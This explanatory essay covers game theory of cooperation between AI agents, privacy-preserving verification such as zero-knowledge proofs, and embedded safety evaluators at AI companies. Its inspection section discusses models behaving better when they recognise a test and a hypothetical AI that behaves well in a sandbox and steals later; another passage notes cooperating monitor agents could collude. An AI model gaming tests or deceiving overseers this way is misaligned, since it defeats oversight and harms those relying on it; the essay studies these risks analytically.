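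Favours that take little from the helper are also difficult to sustain. If helping reduces the helper's payoff by only 0.1, a small difference in how others respond is enough to justify it, but the algorithm is likely to treat such a small difference as unimportant. With *c* at 0.01, cooperation is impossible in this case, even though helping would leave everyone better off than when the reduction was 0.3.

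Spiegler proves that the problem gets worse as the environment becomes more complex. If the cost of helping can take many values, players can't cooperate at *m* or more of them when 2*cm*³ exceeds 1. With *c* at 0.01, they can cooperate at three cost levels at most, even if there are a hundred possible levels. As the number of levels grows, the overall rate of cooperation approaches zero.

The players in this model have enough information, but the algorithm discards details that matter for their decisions because those details have little effect on its average error. An AI system that rarely mispredicts people's behaviour could have the same weakness, since the rare cases may be the ones that show whether a promise or a threat is real.

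This is a theoretical result about one kind of learning, and Spiegler doesn't test it on real systems. It also doesn't apply to algorithms that learn directly which actions pay off, without predicting what others will do. He cites earlier simulations in which pricing algorithms of that kind learned to collude.

### Agents that learn to extort each other

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained AI agents to play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate only if they didn't know at the start who they were facing.

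During training, each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs, which cooperated with fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous round. The agents weren't told which opponent they had, so they had to work it out from its moves. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

The researchers traced this to a chain of three effects. Agents that met many different programs learned to identify an opponent during the game and adjust to it. But an agent that adjusts can be extorted by an opponent that cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the agent and defects often enough to take the larger share. A new agent trained against one that adjusted in this way learned to extort it.

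They then paired two extortionists. Because both still adjusted to their opponent, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and their cooperation increased with further training.

When the researchers instead told the agents at the start of each game which program they faced, or that they faced another learning agent, the agents defected against each other. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adjust during the game, so the opponent has less chance to influence it. Agents that trained only against another learning agent also defected against each other, because they had no variety of opponents to adjust to.

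Withholding information led to cooperation here, but in a different way than in the password game. The missing labels made the agents easier to exploit, whereas Bob's secret had protected him from exploitation. The agents cooperated because each could put pressure on the other. In the program games, by contrast, reading the opponent's code helped. Programs like DupocBot came with a rule for rewarding cooperative opponents, but these agents had to learn any such rule from their payoffs.

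The result comes from small networks playing a single game, with ten training runs for each condition. It concerns what agents learn when identities are hidden during training, so it doesn't show that revealing an opponent's identity after training would make an agent stop cooperating. Developers who want two agents to check each other might not want them to cooperate, because that cooperation could be collusion.

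### What tests can reveal about a language model

When a company uses a widely available language model as its negotiator, its partners can easily try different approaches on the same model to see how it responds before the real negotiation.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against partners that followed a script. Before the game, each model read that its partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. This description was unrelated to how the partner played.

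The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive. The description influenced all three much more than it had people in an earlier version of the experiment, and it influenced GPT-4o most. How the partner played usually mattered even more, but someone who wanted to exploit these models could have started by claiming a good reputation.

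Some of the newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) kept cooperating in the last round of the game, while others systematically defected. A partner who has tested a model knows whether he can safely cheat it at the end or should expect to be cheated himself. Looking therefore helps him both protect himself and exploit the model, as it does in games that combine the startup with a reason to check.

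### How an inspection can fail

An inspection helps only if the AI behaves the same way afterwards. The AI may recognise the test and behave better during it. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier work on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which found that language models give more socially desirable answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them. The effect was larger in more recent models. Answering a questionnaire is very different from handling other people's money honestly, but these results suggest that a model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to.

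Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI can't recognise when it is in a sandbox, and Bobble's game shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a dishonest Bobble recognises the sandbox with probability *r*, and when it does, behaves well there and steals the money later. Even if Alice tests it every time, cheating earns Bobble 150*r* on average, compared with 25 for being honest. If *r* is above one in six, Bobble does better by cheating however often Alice tests, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

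Below that limit, recognition does little harm. At *r* = 10%, Alice has to look about 93% of the time instead of 83%, Bobble cheats 7.8% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's average falls from 16.25 to 15.3. A test that the AI can sometimes recognise may therefore seem to work almost perfectly but become useless with a slightly more capable AI.

In the Joint Project game, both players would benefit if Bob's robot could sometimes recognise that Alice is simulating it and show her a false password. If she thinks there is more than an 8.3% chance of this, she won't risk using the password, because a wrong one would send her to jail. Bob can then join safely.

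The AI that Alice tested may also not be the one she deals with later. Bobble could replace it or give it new instructions after the test, and an honest company might unintentionally change its AI's behaviour with an update. If Bobble can secretly replace the AI whenever it likes, Alice learns nothing from the test about how the AI will treat her money. She needs some way to confirm that the two versions are the same, ideally without seeing everything else in the code.

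### What this means for surveillance policy

The password result gives an argument for privacy laws that even the people doing the surveillance might support. Alice's shop loses its customers because they expect her to use the prediction, and she can't convince them that she won't. If a law made her charge everyone the same price, she would earn $60 again and Bob would come out $15 ahead.

The argument fails if customers don't know about the surveillance or if the predictions are only moderately accurate. The shop then gains at Bob's expense and has no reason to want the law. One can still object that this is unfair to Bob, but that objection doesn't depend on the password result.

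It also offers little protection against a government or an employer that people can't avoid. In the Joint Project game, Alice was worse off for being able to look only because Bob could refuse without losing much. People can keep cooperating under such surveillance because they have no better choice, so their participation doesn't show that it is harmless.

None of the experiments on lie detection and monitoring tested the password result itself. People couldn't avoid being watched by turning down a deal, and the watchers couldn't use what they learned to take the earnings of the people they watched. A direct test would tell people how well a potential partner could predict them, let them decide whether to enter the partnership, and measure how much both sides earned.

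The result isn't an argument against checks that protect the person taking the risk. A lender who uses AI to estimate whether Bob will repay is in much the same position as Alice with Bobble, and a ban could prevent a loan that both of them want. But she might also learn from the same data how desperate he is and how high an interest rate he would accept. A law could let her use the data to decide whether to lend, but not to work out the most she can charge him. This would keep the check that makes the loan possible and remove a reason for Bob not to apply.

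## Proving one will cooperate without revealing everything else

Bob's code in the Joint Project game and the borrower's data each contained information a partner needs and information she could exploit. Cryptography can separate the two by proving one fact about secret data while keeping the rest hidden.

### A proof that gives nothing away

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a tunnel forks just inside its entrance, and the two branches meet at a locked door. Bob claims to know the code for the door. Alice waits outside while he walks down whichever branch he likes. She then comes to the fork and calls out the branch she wants him to return by.

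If Bob knows the code, he can always come out of the branch she names, going through the door if necessary. If he doesn't, he succeeds only when he happened to enter by that branch, which is half the time. Without the code, his chance of succeeding in all of 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

Alice learns nothing about the code, because she could have filmed the same scenes with someone who didn't know it and cut out the failed attempts. For the same reason, her film wouldn't convince anybody else.

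Digital versions use mathematics instead of a tunnel. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they work for any claim that a computer with the secret could check quickly. Some cryptocurrencies use them to show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount.

Bobble could use such a proof to win Alice's trust. It would first publish a fingerprint of its AI, a short code that is calculated from the AI's program and changes if anyone alters the program. It would then prove to Alice, without showing her the program, that the program with this fingerprint cooperates when she hands over her $100,000.

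Such a proof would work better than hiring a programmer to test the AI. Alice had to pay for each test, so she skipped some, and Bobble cheated 7% of the time. If a proof comes with every offer and she can check it for free, she can refuse any offer without one. Bobble then always does best by cooperating, and Alice averages 25 instead of 16.25. Bobble also earns 25, less whatever the proof costs to produce.

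### Checking an encrypted program

Bob may have to satisfy a partner who wants to run her own test on his program. One proposed method uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

Bob encrypts his program and sends it to Alice. She runs a checking program on it, which produces a 1 if Bob's program looks trustworthy and a 0 if it doesn't, along with her digital signature. The result is encrypted, so she sends it to Bob to decrypt. He checks that it contains only a signed 0 or 1, not a copy of his code, and returns the decrypted result to her. He can't forge her signature, so she knows the answer came from her own checker.

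The weakness is that Bob sees the answer but not the question, so Alice could use the check to ask any yes-or-no question. In the Joint Project game, one answer would hardly help her, because there are 456,976 possible passwords. With 18 well-chosen questions, she could learn the exact password 57% of the time, and with 19 she would always learn it. Bob could limit each partner to one check, but several partners could pool their answers.

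Even one answer can reveal too much. The customer in the shop example valued the item at either $60 or $100, so Alice could learn which from a single yes or no and take everything he stood to gain. An agent that gives in to large threats but not small ones has a similar problem, since a few answers would reveal how large a threat must be to work.

Bob is safer if he and Alice agree on a test beforehand. He can then run it himself and give her a zero-knowledge proof of the result, which reveals only what they agreed on. But a dishonest Bob who knows the test can write a program that passes it and cheats in a situation the test doesn't cover. Keeping the test secret protects Alice from this, but the test could then reveal information Bob never agreed to share.

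Either way, the method proves only that a program passed a test. If the program is short and simple, a good checker may be able to prove that it always cooperates. For a large AI model, the checker might only run it in sample situations. A model that defects 20% of the time would pass 14 such tests in a row only 4% of the time, but one that defects only in a rare situation could pass thousands. Encryption keeps the model private but doesn't improve the test, and it still makes checking a large model very slow.

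### The program that was checked and the program that acts

Bob could have an honest program checked and then use a different one. A fingerprint lets Alice confirm that two proofs are about the same program, but not that this program will handle her money.

The most reliable solution is to give the approved program sole control over whatever is at stake. Suppose Alice's bank accepts a payment order only if it comes with a proof that the approved program issued it. Bobble can then run other programs, but they can't move her savings. Contracts that run automatically on a blockchain already work similarly, because the published code moves the money itself. Another option is a chip that signs a statement of which program it is running, though Alice then has to trust the chip's maker.

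These methods are less useful if an agent can act in ways that no bank or chip controls, as when Alice types in Bob's password by hand.

Bob could also offer evidence from his past. After each deal, a public register could list the outcome under a random token, and he could prove that a token is his without giving his name. But if he cooperated in six deals out of ten, he would show Alice only those six. The proof is useful only if it covers his whole record, for example by showing that he hasn't defaulted on any of his last five loans.

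Such a proof could undermine the system described by Bhaskar and Thomas, in which lenders can sustain trust only if they don't know the dates of defaults. A defaulter whose record is about to be clean would prove the date to get a loan. If every borrower can do this, lenders learn the dates and can no longer sustain the punishment for default. The system therefore works only if borrowers cannot reveal the date, even when they want to.

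### Disclosing only to programs that won't misuse it

Economists have long known that when people can prove a fact, staying silent can reveal it. Suppose each seller's goods have a quality of 90, 70 or 50, with equal probability, and each seller knows the quality and can prove it. If no one offered proof, buyers would expect an average quality of 70, so sellers with the best goods prove their quality. Buyers then expect an average of 60 from the sellers who stay silent, so the middle group also proves its quality, and buyers can tell that anyone still silent has the worst goods.

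This process can stop if the proof also reveals something exploitable. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 1 offers a split, and Country 2 either accepts it or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. It could send inspectors to find out, but they would also discover a weak point where a sneak attack would succeed. Country 1 currently knows only that the weak point is in one of two places, and it would lose more from a failed attack than it would gain from a successful one.

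The paper does not specify numbers, so suppose the territory is worth 100 and war reduces each side's payoff by 10. Country 2 wins a war 80% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so its expected payoff from war is 70 or 20, respectively. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2's army is strong.

Offering 70 would guarantee peace but leave Country 1 with only 30. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when its opponent is weak and expects 10 from a war when its opponent is strong, an average of 66. It therefore makes the low offer, which carries a 20% chance of war.

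Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm that it is strong. But Country 1 would then offer 70, which is no more than Country 2 expects from fighting, and would also know where to attack. A strong Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a program that determines what that side does and whether it reveals its private information, depending on the other side's program. Country 2's program opens its bases only to a program that will make an agreed offer and won't attack the weak point. Under the agreement, Country 2 might get 75 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. Country 1 would then average 69 instead of 66, a strong Country 2 would get 75 instead of 70, and there would be no war.

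Their main theorem is that such programs can support an outcome in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The outcome must be feasible, and it must give every player, whatever that player's private information, at least as much on average as the others could hold the player down to by punishing it.

The proof uses programs that reveal their information to each other and carry out the agreement as long as everyone has submitted the expected program. If one player submits something else, the other programs punish that player. They share their secrets with each other to coordinate the punishment, but hide them from the player who deviated, who might use them to escape punishment. Programs that disclosed their secrets to everyone would be exploitable and support fewer agreements.

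The theorem assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure. Otherwise, a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 75. The players also have to be able to reveal all their private information, agree beforehand on how likely each possibility is, and base their actions on a random signal that everyone can see. Above all, the programs have to be binding. Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which of the many possible agreements the players will reach, and they may disagree about which is fair.

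Programs that require an exact copy of the expected program are fragile, as in the simplest program games. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a more flexible program that runs the others to check whether they will disclose their information and cooperate. Like the simulating programs described earlier, it sometimes cooperates without running the others, so that the simulations end. This makes it slightly exploitable. If it does so 1% of the time, a player can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

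Sharing the code may also let the other side read the private information in it. One remedy is to keep the strategy's code separate from the secrets. Another is to place copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other completely but can report only what both agents' rules allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to any current AI system or human institution, because none is transparent enough or can make sufficiently binding commitments. Two AI agents trained by different companies may not be able to recognise each other's commitments, which could be buried in millions of numerical parameters. For now, the theorem describes an ideal that developers could work towards.

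### Calculating with secret inputs

Secure computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to each other. Suppose Bob owes 20, 50 and 30 to three lenders, who want to know his total debt. The first lender splits 20 into three random-looking numbers, such as 64, -81 and 37, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two lenders do the same with their figures. Each lender then adds the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 100, but no lender has seen what Bob owes another.

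This hides the inputs, but a lender could still enter a false figure. The answer can also reveal an input. If there were only two lenders, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

Researchers use the term structured transparency for the wider aim of allowing one use of information while preventing others. Encryption can help achieve this, and so can a rule about who may see a document.

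Rival AI developers might use similar tools to verify an agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs, without exposing their models. Each developer could record fingerprints of its model at regular stages of training. Inspectors would pick some stages at random and repeat them in a sealed facility, which would report only whether the results matched. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stages, checking 60 randomly chosen stages would expose it about 95% of the time. But this wouldn't uncover a training run the developer never declared. The individual tools exist, but using them to verify an agreement between AI developers is still a proposal.

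### Revealing evidence a piece at a time

Sometimes a partner has to see the information itself. Two companies can't build a product together without sharing their designs, and an expert may have to read a design to judge whether it works. Dziuda and Gradwohl point out in *Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns* (2012) that cryptographic proofs are often useless or too expensive in such cases. They ask how much each side should reveal at a time.

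In one model, two players each have evidence, such as a design or a mathematical proof. It is either sound or flawed, and only its owner knows which. If both players have sound evidence and reveal all of it, the project succeeds and benefits both. If only one player's evidence is sound, revealing it harms that player, because the project fails and the other player can use what he has learned. The players take turns revealing evidence, and a player who sees a flaw in the other's evidence stops.

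The simplest method is for Alice to reveal all her evidence and for Bob to reply only if it is sound. Suppose a player loses 1 by revealing all their evidence to someone whose evidence is flawed. Alice then loses 1 if Bob's evidence is flawed, but Bob loses nothing because he already knows whether hers is sound.

Now suppose revealing the first half of the evidence loses its owner only 0.2 but exposes 80% of flaws. Alice reveals her first half, Bob reveals all of his evidence, and Alice then reveals the rest of hers. If Bob's evidence is flawed, Alice finds out after losing 0.2. If Alice's is flawed, Bob notices before revealing his own in 80% of cases and loses 1 in the other 20%, an average loss of 0.2. Together they risk 0.4 instead of 1.

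If leaking the first half instead caused harm of 0.8 and the first half exposed only 20% of flaws, the same method would raise their combined risk to 1.6, and it would be better for one player to reveal everything at once. Dziuda and Gradwohl prove that, in general, splitting the evidence helps if and only if some early part exposes a larger share of the flaws than its share of the harm. Players who can choose the order should therefore begin with evidence that is hard to fake but does little harm if it leaks.

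Going slowly has another advantage if people with flawed evidence also dislike revealing it. Suppose half of all players have flawed evidence, and revealing any piece of evidence harms the giver as much as it benefits the receiver. Alice starts by revealing a ninth of her evidence, measured by its value. The players then take turns revealing two-ninths of their evidence at a time, until Bob reveals his last ninth in the tenth turn.

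A player with flawed evidence can't gain by joining in, because on average he gives away at least as much as he gets. He therefore reveals nothing, so an Alice with sound evidence risks only the first ninth. Dziuda and Gradwohl prove that this risk approaches zero as the number of turns grows. But the method doesn't deter someone with nothing to lose. One of their examples is an undercover police officer who pretends to plan a crime with a suspect and will keep talking as long as the suspect reveals things.

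The threat of ending the exchange protects Alice only because the project needs all the evidence. If the first few pages of a design contain its one valuable idea, she has no safe way to begin sharing it. Dziuda and Gradwohl note that a benevolent expert who saw both sides' evidence would easily solve the problem, but they doubt that anyone with enough expertise would be disinterested.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

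AI companies are trying a version of this solution. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators see confidential information and publish their conclusions, while most of the evidence stays secret. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

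Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving access to its internal systems to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' findings.

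OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside organisations. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the AI safety group Apollo Research says it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. The six will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training.

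| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and free discussion only with approved staff |
| Publication | The company can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | The company can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

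Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but OpenAI's programme falls well short of that. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the access very narrow and says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. In a more detailed critique, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

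A company could show an outside tester one model and use another. Evaluators inside the company who can see training records and internal use have a better chance of noticing the difference, but they could still miss things they don't have access to. For example, if OpenAI's employees discuss a problem only on Slack, Apollo's team may never hear of it.

The public has to trust the evaluators' judgement because it can't check the evidence as Alice could check a mathematical proof. The evaluators can make it easier to trust them by saying which conclusions depend on secrets. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewers tried to mark every conclusion that drew on unpublished evidence, including five passages missing from the public version.

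It also matters whether evaluators can say that a company has refused them something. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they hide. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. As with the sellers who could prove their quality, a public refusal gives people a reason to suspect bad news. If Apollo couldn't disclose refusals, readers couldn't tell whether a gap in its report meant that OpenAI had hidden a problem or that there was nothing to find.

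These arrangements are too new to have shown much. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. But METR was already reviewing such reports a year earlier, so the new reviews are weak evidence of what working inside the company adds. Less prominent evaluators have fewer rights. Reuters reports that those on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

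Both companies also choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to publish a damaging report, much as a selfish borrower repays to get another loan. Evaluators could therefore benefit from a reputation for being easy on the company, unless someone other than the company chooses them.
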